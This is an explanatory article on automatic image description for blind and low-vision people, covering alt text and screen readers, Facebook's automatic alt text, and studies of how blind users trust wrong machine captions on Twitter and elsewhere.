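# Automatic image description for blind and low-vision people: uses, errors and trust

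## Alt text, screen readers and machine descriptions of images

Automatic image description uses software to put into words what a picture shows. Blind and low-vision people come across it on web pages, in social media feeds and in online shops, and they use it through their phone cameras to read a label or find out what is in a room. A description takes seconds and costs the user little or nothing. But the person who needs it usually cannot check it by eye, so they may believe a well-written mistake.

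### What a screen reader does with an image

Most blind people use a computer or phone through a screen reader, a program that turns what is on the screen into speech or braille. The main ones on Windows are JAWS, which is commercial, and NVDA, which is free. Apple's devices come with its own screen reader, VoiceOver. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 55.0% of respondents gave JAWS as their main screen reader on a desktop or laptop and 32.9% gave NVDA. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, did not control the sample, so the shares are rough.

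A screen reader can read text aloud, but an image is only a grid of coloured dots, so the words for it have to be supplied separately. They usually come from alt text, a short text in the page's code that the screen reader speaks in place of the image. HTML, the language of web pages, has supported alt text since a 1993 draft.

Suppose a village hall puts a photograph of its side entrance on its website. Whoever edits the site could write the code for the image in any of these ways:

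```html
<img src="IMG_4471.jpg" alt="Side entrance: green door up three steps, handrail on the right">

<img src="IMG_4471.jpg" alt="">

<img src="IMG_4471.jpg">
```

If an image has alt text, a blind visitor hears the word "graphic" and then the description. If the alt text is empty (`alt=""`), the screen reader skips the image. If the alt attribute is missing, the result depends on the program. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, warns in *Decorative Images* that some screen readers read the file name instead, so the visitor hears something like "I M G 4471 dot J P G".

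Screen readers should often skip an image. Under the HTML standard (WHATWG, *Embedded content*), an empty alt attribute marks an image as decoration or as a repeat of something already in the page's text. This suits borders and stock photographs of handshakes, since describing them would only clutter what the user hears. On the photograph of the entrance, an empty attribute does harm, because the visitor may never learn that the photograph is there. A missing attribute means that the image may matter but nobody has supplied words for it. Browsers may then try to fill the gap, for instance by recognising any text in the image, but WHATWG forbids web developers to rely on this.

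Website home pages often have images without alt text. Each year WebAIM runs an automatic checker over the home pages of the million most popular websites. In the 2026 scan, 53.1% of those pages had images with no alt text (Wissiak, *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*), down from 55.5% a year earlier (WebAIM, 2025). Missing alt text fails the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which require text alternatives. The small improvement is less encouraging than it looks because the average home page now has 66.6 images, up from 58.6 in 2025. More than one image in four has missing, repetitive or questionable alt text (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026, *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*), or about 17 on an average home page.

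"Questionable" alt text includes "image", "blank" and file names. According to Wissiak, 10.8% of the images that had alt text in 2026 had questionable text or text that repeated its surroundings. Of the images without alt text, 45% were links, which is a worse problem for people navigating a site. When an image is the only thing inside a link, a screen reader relies on its alt text to identify the link. Without it, the screen reader may read out the file name or the address of the linked page.

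These figures understate the problem. The checker can detect missing or obviously useless descriptions, but it cannot detect plausible descriptions that are false. It also does not count an empty alt attribute as missing, even when the image is important. A site could therefore improve its result by filling every gap with machine-written text, even if the text was poor.

### Who supplies the words

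A page's author is best placed to describe its images, because the right description depends on what each image is there for. WHATWG illustrates this with the coat of arms of Carouge, a Swiss municipality. Next to the town's name in a sentence, the picture is decorative and takes an empty alt attribute. After the words "Home town:", where the picture stands in for the name, the right alt text is "Carouge". In a passage on heraldry, the alt text describes a lion sitting in front of a tree. In a detective story where the S-shape of the lion's tail is the clue, the alt text has to include that shape. WebAIM's *Alternative Text* gives the example of a maple leaf, which may represent Canada or may just be a leaf, and notes that an algorithm cannot tell which without the context of the page.

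When an image has no alt text, or the thing to be described is an object such as a tin in a cupboard, a sighted person can help. For most of history this was a relative, friend or neighbour. Hans Jørgen Wiberg, a Danish furniture craftsman who was losing his sight, grew frustrated at always having to call on family and friends, the chief executive of the company he founded told Hadley, an organisation for people with vision loss. He created Be My Eyes, an app launched in 2015 that connects a blind person to a sighted volunteer through one-way video from the caller's phone and two-way audio. The company says the average wait is under ten seconds. Common tasks include reading appliance displays, matching clothes and working vending machines. By March 2026 the app had more than a million blind or low-vision users and over ten million volunteers (Be My Eyes, 2026).

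Aira offers a professional version. Its staff, called visual interpreters, see the caller's video and location and can look up maps or search the web during the call. Users pay by subscription, but calls are free at thousands of partner locations, including shops and workplaces. One reviewer of the app describes an interpreter guiding a user's finger to the right digits of a passcode after the phone's screen reader stopped working.

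A human helper can ask what the caller wants to know, and can say "tilt it towards you" when the label is out of frame. But a stranger then sees the caller's kitchen or bank letter, and some people dislike asking for help many times a day, even when the helper is willing.

The remaining source is software, whose descriptions reach the user by two routes. A website can add automatic alt text to its pages, where it is presented exactly as an author's words would be. Or the user can request an on-demand description from an app, a browser or the screen reader itself. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 60.1% of respondents said they commonly use AI for this. A sighted site owner could check automatic alt text against the picture before publishing it, though this may not happen. An on-demand description goes straight to someone who generally cannot make that check. To help with this, Aira's app lets the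 user have an interpreter confirm the software's description of a photograph.

### From lists of objects to free text

The software has changed in two broad steps. In the 2010s, developers trained models to recognise a fixed set of things, using large numbers of photographs that people had labelled. For a new photograph, the model gave each label a confidence score, its estimate of how likely the label was to be right. The village hall's picture might score 0.97 for "door", 0.81 for "stairs" and 0.12 for "dog". The program kept the labels above some threshold and put them in a list or a short sentence, such as "A door and stairs, outdoors." A higher threshold produced fewer false labels but more often left the user with no description. Some systems composed the sentence more freely, but they still gave only one brief caption, and the user could not ask follow-up questions. The systems also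 could not mention a handrail if the developers had not included "handrail" among the labels.

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, removed that limit. In a typical design the software cuts the photograph into small tiles, converts each tile into a string of numbers, and feeds these to a language model along with the user's request. The model then computes a probability for every word that could come next:

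P(next word | image, all the words so far)

The program picks one of the likelier words, or often a piece of a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the description is complete. It answers a follow-up question, such as "How many steps are there?", in the same way, by adding the question to the end of the text and continuing from there. In the Be My Eyes app, for instance, the user takes a picture, gets a description within a few seconds and can then tap "Ask more".

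The formula also explains how a description can include a detail that is not in the photograph. The probability of the next word depends on both the image and the patterns of language in the model's training data. Usually the two favour the same word. But where the picture is dark, blurred or cut off, the image may barely favour one word over another, and the language patterns then determine the choice. Sentences about entrances to public buildings often mention ramps, so after "a green door up three steps, with", the most likely continuation may be a ramp, even if the photograph shows none. The procedure does not require each noun to match some part of the picture.

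Once a description mentions a ramp that isn't in the image, the model's later words build on it and may add a metal railing. If the user asks "Are you sure about the ramp?", the model continues a conversation that already includes the ramp, so its reply may correct the mistake or elaborate on it. Developers can train models to reply that a detail is not visible, which helps, but this depends on the model having some internal sign that the evidence is weak. Word probabilities are a poor substitute for that sign, because a high probability means that a word fits well at that point in the text, not that the object is in the image.

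Older systems also made false detections, but they reported them as bare nouns from a short list, and a user who knew the system could treat the list with suspicion. When a vision-language model reports a ramp that isn't there, it uses the same fluent prose as it does for a real door.

### Kinds of error

The photograph of the side entrance shows a green door in an ivy-covered stone wall, with three steps up to it and a handrail on the right. Here are four faulty descriptions of it.

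| Kind of error | Description | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A green door up three steps, with a ramp on the left. | The photograph holds no evidence of a ramp. |
| Wrong detail | A blue door up three steps, with a handrail on the right. | The door is there, but it is green. |
| Omission | A green door in an ivy-covered stone wall. | Every word is true, and the steps are missing. |
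| Missed purpose | A green door up three steps, with a handrail on the right. | On the hall's home page this picture is the link to the booking form. |

It is useful to distinguish a hallucination, which describes an object that is not in the picture, from a wrong detail, such as calling an object blue when it is not. A visitor who goes looking for the misdescribed object still has something to find. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since the picture contains no evidence of the blue color either.

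Sighted readers can see from the photograph that the description is wrong about the ramp and the blue door, and they can see the steps it leaves out. The design of the page usually makes it clear that the image leads to a booking form. To sighted readers, a bad description is a curiosity or an annoyance, if they come across it at all.

Missing alt text is easier for a blind visitor to notice than a false description. A visitor who hears a file name knows that a picture has no description, but one who hears about a ramp that doesn't exist has no sign of the mistake. The false ramp is the dangerous error here, since a wheelchair user might plan a journey around it. The visitor discovers it only when something else contradicts it, such as the text of the page, a second description, a phone call to the hall, or the steps themselves on arrival.

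Getting the door's colour wrong is a milder error, because a passer-by asked for directions would probably work out which door was meant. But the harm from a wrong detail depends on the subject, and a wrong digit in the dose on a medicine packet could be dangerous.

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because, unlike false statements, they can't conflict with something the reader knows. Follow-up questions help only when a visitor has reason to expect something, such as steps, and thinks to ask about it. People who have used canes for years may well ask about steps routinely, but someone who has recently lost their sight may not.

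Of the errors in image descriptions, missing the image's purpose is the one a blind visitor can most often catch without help, because the evidence is in the rest of the page, which the screen reader reads aloud. A link named "A green door up three steps" is plainly odd, but the visitor still has to follow it to find out where it goes, which becomes tiring on a page with a dozen such links.

People with low vision fall somewhere in between, depending on the picture. Someone using a magnifier might see that the door is green but be unable to make out the steps, and so could catch an error about the door's color but not one about the steps in the same description.

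## Facebook's automatic alt text

In April 2016 Facebook began supplying automatic alt text for the photos its users post, using an older kind of software limited to a fixed set of labels. Until then, a screen reader user who reached a photo in the feed heard only the name of the person who had shared it and the word "photo", according to the launch announcement, Wu, Pique and Wieland's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Help Blind People ‘See’ Facebook*. One blind woman told Facebook (2016) that she commented on photos anyway by rewording other people's comments, or by writing something like "nice pic" when she had no other clues.

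Facebook first released the feature on iPhones and iPads, in English, in five countries. People were sharing more than two billion photos a day across its apps, far too many for volunteers to describe.

### From photo to list

Facebook had to decide beforehand what the software could mention. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the procedure from the company's research paper and public statements. Thirty people looked through photos from a random set of 200,000 and picked out three to ten prominent things in each. Facebook ranked these "concepts" by how often they came up, took the top 200 and removed 103, leaving 97 that included "baby", "beard", "pizza" and "tennis". It removed some because people might dispute them ("young", "happy"), others because an algorithm would struggle to learn them ("landmark"), and words for gender on the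 grounds that a photo does not settle a person's gender.

A neural network trained on millions of example images detected the concepts in each photo, and the program dropped any concept whose confidence score was too low. Project lead Shaomei Wu said in AccessWorld's *What Facebook Wants You to Know about Automatic Alternative Text* that Facebook ran this recognition on every upload but composed alt text only for photos that a screen reader user came across.

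The program then put the surviving concepts in a fixed order. People came first, with a count based on the number of faces and a note of whether they were smiling. Objects followed, starting with the one the software had scored highest, and the setting came last. Facebook's engineers gave this example: "Image may contain: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor." The concepts Facebook published include no doors, steps or handrails, so a visitor might have heard the village hall's photograph described as "Image may contain: outdoor".

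Software that wrote whole sentences already existed in 2016, and Facebook was working on it, but its engineers judged it too inaccurate for photos as varied as Facebook's. Hanley and colleagues cite a second reason from the company's paper, which is that researchers had designed and tested such models for sighted people, so the models tended to pick out what sighted people care about. With a list, the program can also drop a doubtful item, such as "dog", and keep the rest. In a sentence such as "a child feeding a dog", the verb may be wrong even if both nouns are right. But a list doesn't show how its items relate, so "person, horse" could describe someone riding a horse or someone who has just fallen off one.

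The designers also tried attaching a percentage to each concept. Schiller and Farivar (2017) reported in *Accessibility Research* that participants disliked this because it made the system feel ominous or robotic and made them believe it less. Facebook dropped the percentages, set a demanding threshold and opened every description with "Image may contain". That phrase is honest, but it is the same every time, so readers can't tell which item is doubtful. The designers treated the participants' disbelief as a flaw in the design, although some disbelief was justified. If a list has five concepts, each right 80% of the time (the minimum Facebook allowed), and the errors are independent, all five are right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Many concepts did better than the minimum, so this is close to a worst case.

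### What a higher threshold costs

Facebook set a minimum precision of 0.8, meaning that at least 80 percent of the photos given a label had to show the thing named. The figure was as high as 0.99 for some concepts. Press accounts misreported this as the software being "80 percent confident" about a photo. A confidence score is the model's output for one photo. People measure precision by checking a sample of labelled photos, and developers can then adjust the cut-off score for each concept until its labels are right often enough.

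Raising the cut-off removes true labels as well as false ones. In an invented example, 1,000 photos include 100 with a dog, and the developers try three cut-offs.

| Cut-off score | Photos labelled "dog" | Right | Wrong | Precision | Dog photos found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 120 | 84 | 36 | 0.70 | 84% |
| 0.80 | 90 | 72 | 18 | 0.80 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 0.98 | 49% |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 removes 18 false dog tags and 12 correct ones. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 removes another 17 false tags and 23 correct ones. Whether a higher threshold is better depends on how much worse a false tag is than a missing one.

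Facebook thought false labels were much worse. Schiller and Farivar explained that a user who hears that a friend's photo contains a child, when it shows a small woman, may leave an embarrassing comment. Facebook's researchers were also mindful that Google's image tagging had labelled Black people as gorillas, and they did not want to give such a label to someone who could not see that it was false. For a few sensitive concepts they set the threshold at 0.98. They considered asking the person who posted a photo to confirm its description first, but feared that this would make blind users feel indebted and would burden people whose photos screen reader users might never open.

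At launch, the software found at least one concept in just over half of Facebook's photos and left the rest without a description. *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2017) later reported that it found at least one concept in over 75% of a random sample.

Precision also depends on the test photos. If only 10 of the 1,000 photos had a dog in them and the model made mistakes at the same rates, the model would correctly tag about 7 photos as containing a dog at the 0.80 cut-off and wrongly tag about 20, a precision of roughly 0.26. Facebook measured its concepts on public photos from its own site, so the 0.8 precision did not necessarily hold for private albums.

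### The field study

Facebook tested the feature on about 9,000 people who used its iPhone and iPad app with VoiceOver. Researchers randomly assigned them to use the app with or without automatic alt text, then collected two weeks of activity data and surveyed them, according to *Automatic Alt-text* (2017). People who had the feature reported that photos were easier to interpret and more engaging, and that Facebook was more useful in general.

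Schiller and Farivar report that 73% of the control group said it had been "extremely hard" to tell what the last few photos in their feed were about, compared with 42% of the test group. Only 2% of the control group answered "somewhat easy", compared with 23% of the test group. The test group also said they were more likely to like or react to photos, and were more likely to think that Facebook cared about accessibility. When Facebook asked for suggestions, 29% wanted the software to read out text in images and 26% wanted more detail about people.

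Random assignment strengthens this design because it makes the two groups alike at the start. The survey weakens it, because only about 550 people who described themselves as blind or visually impaired answered, roughly 6% of the sample, and they may be keener than those who ignored it. The researchers also told the test group that they had switched on an experimental feature and asked for consent. Knowing that Facebook had done something for them could easily have raised these people's opinion of the company. This is less likely to explain the whole 31-point gap in "extremely hard" answers, because the control group heard little beyond the word "photo".

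Respondents rated how easy it was to tell what a photo was about, but nobody checked whether they had understood it correctly. A false label would make a photo feel easier to interpret just as a true one would. Even with the feature on, 42% found their photos extremely hard to make out.

### Sharing one's own photos

Posting a bad photo is usually riskier than misreading a friend's, and Zhao and colleagues, from Cornell and Facebook, studied whether descriptions would help people who post photos. They first interviewed 12 legally blind Facebook users, two of whom had enough sight to use magnification. The users posted photos for ordinary reasons, such as showing friends a trip or a dog, but half worried that a bad photo would embarrass them and draw attention to their disability. One had stopped posting after someone told her that her photo was sideways. Most relied on family or friends to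 check photos first, and many were tired of having to ask.

The researchers then added descriptions to the screen in Facebook's Android app where users choose a photo to post. The descriptions used the 97 concepts plus the names of Facebook friends who had allowed face recognition. They also covered whether each face was blurry or smiling and whether its eyes were open. Six of the interviewees used the feature for a week. They filled in a short survey every day, and the app logged what they did.

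All six found the descriptions useful, rating them 7 out of 10 on average. They used them mostly to remember what was in an album and to clear out bad pictures. The detail they most often named as useful was whether a face was blurry. This mattered especially to the two with low vision, who could make out the general content of a photo but not its sharpness, although both had said in the interviews that a bit of blur didn't bother them.

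None of the six was ready to post a photo based on a description alone. Even when they felt the description was correct, all of them said they would still prefer a sighted person to confirm it. On average they browsed their albums with the feature six times that week and posted twice. The gap is weak evidence of distrust, because at least one of them had nothing he wanted to post. Their comments are stronger evidence. A woman with hundreds of Facebook contacts said that she didn't want to make a fool of herself, and that using the tool on its own would take a lot of faith.

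Participants' estimates of the software's accuracy ranged from 10% to 90% and averaged 63%, although every concept had reached a precision of at least 0.8 in Facebook's own tests. Blind people's photos are more often dark or blurred than the ones Facebook had tested on, which probably explains part of the difference. The confidence threshold explains another part. One participant could still tell that there were people in her action shots, but the software did not mention them. It had detected them, but the blur had pushed the confidence score below the cut-off. Omissions like this one do not lower precision, but users who remember taking the picture take them into account when judging accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling the user that the photo has a quality problem instead of silently dropping the uncertain items.

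The same participant asked for wording that varied with certainty, such as "probably contains a dog" for a strong detection and "might contain a dog" for a weak one. Facebook's earlier testers had rejected percentages, but graded words might have been easier to accept, and Zhao and colleagues point to an experiment on Twitter that also favoured stating uncertainty clearly. A study of six people over one week cannot settle the matter, but it does show that people check more when a mistake would have worse consequences. Most participants had some way to check. Some compared the description with their memory of the scene, and the two with low vision magnified the photo, but neither method is much use for a stranger's photo in the feed.

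### Later versions and complaints

Instagram, which Facebook owned, gained automatic alt text in November 2018, along with a field where people could write their own (Instagram (2018)). In January 2021 Facebook made a larger change by introducing a new model. It had trained the first one on images that people labelled by hand, which was slow and had limited the model to about 100 concepts. It trained the new one on billions of public Instagram images, using their hashtags as rough labels. Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) reports that the number of concepts rose to over 1,200. A second model estimated where things were and how large they looked. A user could now hear "May be a selfie of 2 people, outdoors, the Leaning Tower of Pisa", and could ask for a longer version with counts and positions. Disability Insider (2021) reported that asking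 for it required a VoiceOver custom action on an iPhone and a long press on Android. Descriptions were still hedged, now with the shorter "May be". For a time they also named people who had opted in to face recognition, but Facebook removed the names in November 2021, when it cut back its use of that technology.

The best-known complaints were about vagueness. Hanley and colleagues recall that the accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet called the feature "famously useless in the blind community" while the mainstream press was praising it. Many sighted users first saw the alt text on 3 July 2019, when an outage displayed it in place of Facebook's pictures, and mocked it. The artist Lior Zalmanson had already run famous photographs through the software for an exhibition. It described a picture of President Kennedy's car in Dallas, moments before the assassination, as "Ten people, car". More recently,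 Case Western Reserve University warned its staff that a photo of the university's mascot holding a license plate had received the description "1 person, standing and outdoor".

Some of that vagueness was policy. Facebook withheld gender entirely, although users of social networks have told researchers that they want to know the gender, race and appearance of people in photos. Museums that write descriptions by hand withhold less. Hanley and colleagues quote the Cooper Hewitt design museum's rule that descriptions should share whatever a sighted person can see, including gender where it is clearly performed or verifiable. But museum staff can take the time to look up who is in a picture, while Facebook was receiving some 350 million photos a day.

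Facebook's alt text can also be plainly wrong about people and animals. In *Signals of Provenance* (2025), an interview study of how sighted and blind people recognise AI-made media, a blind participant said that Facebook had labelled a photo of a puppy in their own lap "A picture of child and cat". The participant caught the error because they knew what the photo showed, and concluded that nobody should rely on automatic descriptions. Another participant was pleased to find a description on an Instagram post but did not know whether Instagram or AI had supplied it.

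### Meta's apps in 2026

Meta still leaves alt text optional on Facebook and Instagram. Bluesky requires it on every image, according to *Accessibility Capabilities of Social Media Platforms* (Deacon, 2026). If the person posting leaves it out, both of Meta's apps may generate a description, but the American Foundation for the Blind advises people to write their own because theirs will generally be more accurate and informative. Instagram's help page attributes its automatic text to object recognition and explains how to replace it before or after posting. The University of South Carolina tells its staff not to depend on Facebook's version, which it calls "often inaccurate and limited". Instagram does not generate audio description for video, according to the American Foundation for the Blind's *Accessibility and Instagram*, so blind viewers depend on what the video's maker says aloud.

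Meta has put more capable AI into its smart glasses, and *How We're Advancing Accessibility at Meta* (Williams, 2025) announced an option for detailed descriptions of the wearer's surroundings. Facebook's posting tools can still prevent people from publishing their own image descriptions. Accessible Social's *Accessibility Advisories* lists no way to add them to Facebook Stories or ads. It also warns that Meta Business Suite, the company's tool for organisations, publishes scheduled posts without the descriptions people wrote for them.

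## An experiment with wrong captions on Twitter

Zhao and colleagues argued for stating uncertainty clearly, citing a Twitter experiment from *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017). The four researchers, from Microsoft Research, Indiana University and the University of Washington, asked what blind people do with a caption that makes no sense, and whether different wording would make them more suspicious of it.

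Earlier researchers had usually tested captioning software by measuring how closely its captions matched captions written by sighted people, or by asking sighted people to rate a caption while looking at the picture. A blind Twitter user has only the caption, the text of the tweet and some idea of who posted it.

### Six listeners and fourteen tweets

The researchers first met with six blind people, aged 24 to 57, who used Twitter on an Apple device with VoiceOver. After watching them go through their own feeds, the researchers directed them to an account made for the study. It held 14 tweets on subjects such as news, politics and celebrities, each with a picture and a caption from Microsoft's image-description software. Six of the captions were mostly accurate, four were correct but lacked something important, and four were completely wrong. The captions typically began with a phrase that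 reflected the software's confidence score, such as "I'm 98% sure that's" or "I'm not really sure but I think it's". The researchers explained these phrases and told the participants that captions would sometimes be wrong.

In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people might say "our best days are behind us", and added "Let's prove them wrong." The picture was a black-and-white photograph of her walking onto a stage, with a crowd behind her. The caption was "a man is doing a trick on a skateboard at night", after a warning that the software was not really confident.

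A 56-year-old participant said the tweet made more sense if the skateboarder in the caption was an older man, because she had seen people in their nineties do amazing things. Earlier she had told the researchers that she only half trusted captions, and that she had her daughter look at a photo before she retweeted it. But she admitted that she would probably have retweeted this one as a picture of a skateboarder, and that her friends would then have asked whether she was supporting Clinton.

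The other participants did much the same. A *New York Times* tweet asking why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people had a picture of two copies of Michelangelo's David, one with an arm around the other. The software captioned it as a person holding a tennis racquet. One man decided that the tennis player might be gay. Another could not think of a connection but wanted to read the article to find out where the tennis came in. He allowed for small errors by the software, saying he would understand if the racquet turned out to be a badminton paddle.

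Participants noticed the warnings and mostly found them funny. One called the confidence levels the least useful thing he heard, saying that everybody knows a computer wrote the caption. A software developer said that he might not trust a caption if he couldn't see how it related to the tweet. When he learned what the pictures really showed, he was shocked that the software could be "THAT wrong". He still preferred more information that might be false to less information that was reliable.

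Inventing a link can be a reasonable response. People often post pictures that are only loosely connected with their words, so an odd caption may correctly describe an odd picture. How likely that is depends on how often captions are right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener believes 90% of captions are right, and that 5% of right captions and 50% of wrong ones sound out of place. Out of 1,000 tweets, the listener should then expect 45 right captions that sound out of place and 50 wrong ones, so an odd caption is almost as likely to be right as wrong. But the software's score for the skateboard caption was only 23%. Starting from 23% instead of 90%, the listener should expect about 12 right captions that sound out of place and 385 wrong ones. The participants' mistake was not taking the warning into account.

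With only six people in a laboratory, the study can show that this happens but not how often. The researchers also asked participants to think aloud, which may have encouraged them to make up stories, since a person who has to say something about a puzzling tweet will probably try to explain it.

### Four ways to admit doubt

MacLeod and colleagues then recruited 100 adults with visual impairments for a larger online experiment. Each respondent went through ten tweets in random order, again with a warning that the captions might not be accurate. They rated how much each caption helped them understand the image and the tweet, and then how much they trusted the captions overall. Finally, they chose the images they wanted to know more about and gave reasons, which could include trusting or distrusting the caption.

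The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of four wordings. Positive framing gives the chance that the caption is right, and negative framing gives the chance that it is wrong. Psychologists had already found that this matters in other settings: people are warier of an operation when they hear the chance of dying than when they hear the matching chance of survival. The researchers also varied whether the caption gave the odds as a percentage or in words. For a caption with a score of 80% and one with a score of 10%, respondents heard these openings:

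| Framing | Form | Score of 80% | Score of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Number | "There's an 80% chance that's…" | "There's a 10% chance that's…" |
| Positive | Words | "I'm really confident that's…" | "I'm only sort of confident that's…" |
| Negative | Number | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's…" | "There's a 90% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's…" |
| Negative | Words | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think that's…" | "I have absolutely no idea, but my best guess is that it's…" |

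The researchers chose four tweets whose captions clashed with the text, four whose captions fitted it and two in between.

| Tweet | Caption | Score | What the picture showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clash** | | | |
| Clinton on proving people wrong | Man doing a trick on a skateboard | 23% | Clinton on a stage |
| *New York Times* on Italy and gay people | Person holding a tennis racquet | 10% | Two statues of David |
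| Seattle police on a robber's abandoned pants | Person on a surf board in a skate park | 5% | A poem about getting dressed |
| ESPN on an alligator at a golf course | Horse on a lush green field | 98% | An alligator on a golf course |
| **Fit** | | | |
| Request for wildlife photos | Bear swimming | 25% | Two otters |
| Joke about intruding in one's own kitchen | Cat on a counter | 80% | Three cats on counters |
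| Buzzfeed on "disrespectful" sandwiches | Close-up of a sandwich | 52% | Two meagre open sandwiches |
| Whole Foods on summer entertaining | Plate of food with broccoli | 94% | Pasta with pesto and basil |
| **In between** | | | |
| Pokémon Go joke | Cat on a couch | 99% | A cat on a couch |
| *Harvard Business Review* on political events | Table with plates of food and Donald Trump | 99% | A laid table with a picture of Trump's head |

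Respondents rated their overall trust in the captions 3.9 out of 5 on average, although at least six of the ten captions named something that was not in the picture. The four groups did not differ significantly on this question.

When captions clashed with their tweets, respondents with negative framing trusted them less than respondents with positive framing did (an average of 1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale). They also found these captions less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). The researchers recommended negative framing. They found no significant difference between numbers and words, so they left that choice to designers.

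### How small the effect is

Each respondent rated four clashing captions, so a gap of 0.2 amounts to rating one of the four a little less than one step lower. The researchers report an effect size of r = 0.17, where 0 would mean that framing had no bearing on the ratings. Squaring r gives about 0.03, so framing accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in the ratings' ranks. If one rating were drawn at random from each group, the one from the positive group would be higher about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if framing had no effect.

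The calculation also treats the ratings as more independent than they are. The researchers obtained r by dividing their test statistic, Z, by the square root of the number of ratings:

r = Z / √N = 3.37 / √400 ≈ 0.17

But the 400 ratings came from 100 people, and someone who doubts one caption probably tends to doubt the next. A standard correction for this divides Z by √(1 + 3ρ), where ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person. If ρ is 0.3, Z falls to about 2.4, which is still above the usual cut-off of 1.96. Z falls below 1.96 only if ρ is above about 0.65. So the effect is probably real, though small.

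Respondents with negative framing also rated the captions that fitted their tweets as slightly more helpful for understanding the image (4.0 against 3.8). This finding is less certain, since the same correction reduces its Z from 2.36 to about 1.7. MacLeod and colleagues welcomed it as a sign that people were relying more on captions that made sense. But one of those captions described a pair of otters as a bear, and another described basil as broccoli, so relying on them more was not an improvement in those cases.

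The confidence scores had little effect on trust. Captions with high scores received an average trust rating of 2.0, and captions with low scores received 1.96. Three of the four low-scoring captions also clashed with their tweets, so respondents had two reasons to doubt them.

### Weak points in the design

The experiment tested ways of framing the software's confidence scores, but some of those scores were badly misleading, which made the warnings misleading too. The software gave a score of 98% to a caption that called an alligator a horse. Respondents who heard the wordings without numbers were told "I'm absolutely sure" or "There's no way I'm wrong about this" before that caption, which made nonsense of the tweet. Of the four captions with scores above 90%, only the one about the cat on the couch had no mistakes. The researchers had picked the tweets for their extremes, so these results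 don't show how reliable the scores were in general.

The positive and negative wordings also differ in more than their framing. "I'm only sort of confident" and "I have absolutely no idea" are supposed to express the same score, but the second admits much more doubt, which may explain some of the extra distrust. For the Clinton tweet, the paper's list of wordings pairs a 23% chance of being right with a 67% chance of being wrong, not 77%. If respondents heard the 67% figure, the negative warning was milder than it should have been.

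Every group heard a warning of some kind, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning works better than none. It also relied on what people said about their trust, and nobody had to act on a caption.

The sample suits a study of Twitter better than a study of blind people in general. The researchers recruited through Twitter hashtags and advertisements, and the median respondent had posted 3,918 tweets. The average age was 34, 69% were men, and 44% had a career involving technology. Education and technical skill did not predict trust, so the large share of respondents with technology careers may not have skewed the results on trust much. But the oldest respondent was 66, and many people lose their sight later than that.

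### Later tests of the same ideas

In the same year, Salisbury, Kamar and Morris tested captions from the same Microsoft software on 85 tweets from the Twitter project, in *Toward Scalable Social Alt Text*. Online workers, presumably sighted, rated how helpful each caption would be without seeing the picture, then rated it again after seeing the picture. The average rating for the automatic captions fell from 2.91 to 1.85 out of 5. For captions that another worker had corrected, it rose slightly, from 3.63 to 3.74. The fall measures how much the automatic captions misled people who couldn't check them against the picture.

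Salisbury and colleagues also let a worker who couldn't see the picture question one who could and then write a description. The ratings give little support to their conclusion that it is often better to start with no caption than with a wrong one. Independent raters who had seen the pictures gave an average of 3.65 to descriptions that started from no caption and 3.64 to those that started from an automatic one. When seven blind and low-vision people tried the same task with automatic captions, their descriptions scored 3.80. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) nevertheless reports, as a finding about blind users, that human help could not undo the damage of wrong output. Being able to ask questions seems to have repaired much of the harm in these tests.

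The closest thing to a replication of the trust finding is *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024), which used objects that people could hold. The researchers sent 15 groceries to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people, who identified them with a phone app built for the study. The app named a product, or answered "Don't know" when its confidence was low, and about 76% of its labels were right. Participants caught only about half of the wrong labels and did no better when they repeated the task. They were certain or very certain 84% of the time when they accepted a wrong label, compared with 90% when they accepted a right one. Eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify. Hong and Kacorri attribute the misses partly to products that feel alike, such as cans of Coke and Diet Coke.

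Studies of chatbots that answer in text disagree about how much a statement of confidence affects people's judgments. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults an answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose, some marked as high or low confidence. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and of low-confidence ones at 3.62, a gap about as small as the one on Twitter. In interviews, some people thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its work.

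*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports far larger differences. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". People may rely more on such phrases when they have little else to judge an answer by, whereas those in Warren and colleagues' experiment had a full answer to read. If so, blind listeners should rely heavily on the phrase, but they did not in the Twitter experiment.

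### What applies to fluent descriptions

Microsoft's 2016 software is long out of date. It wrote one sentence per picture and could mistake a page of verse for a surfer, whereas current vision-language models would read the verse out. Blind users now have fewer absurdly mismatched captions to explain away. But when a model uses patterns of language to fill a gap in a picture, the detail it invents usually suits the context, so the error is more like the bear and broccoli captions than the skateboarder one. MacLeod and colleagues found that framing made no difference to trust in captions that fitted their tweets, so rewording the warning is unlikely to protect users from the errors that modern models tend to make.

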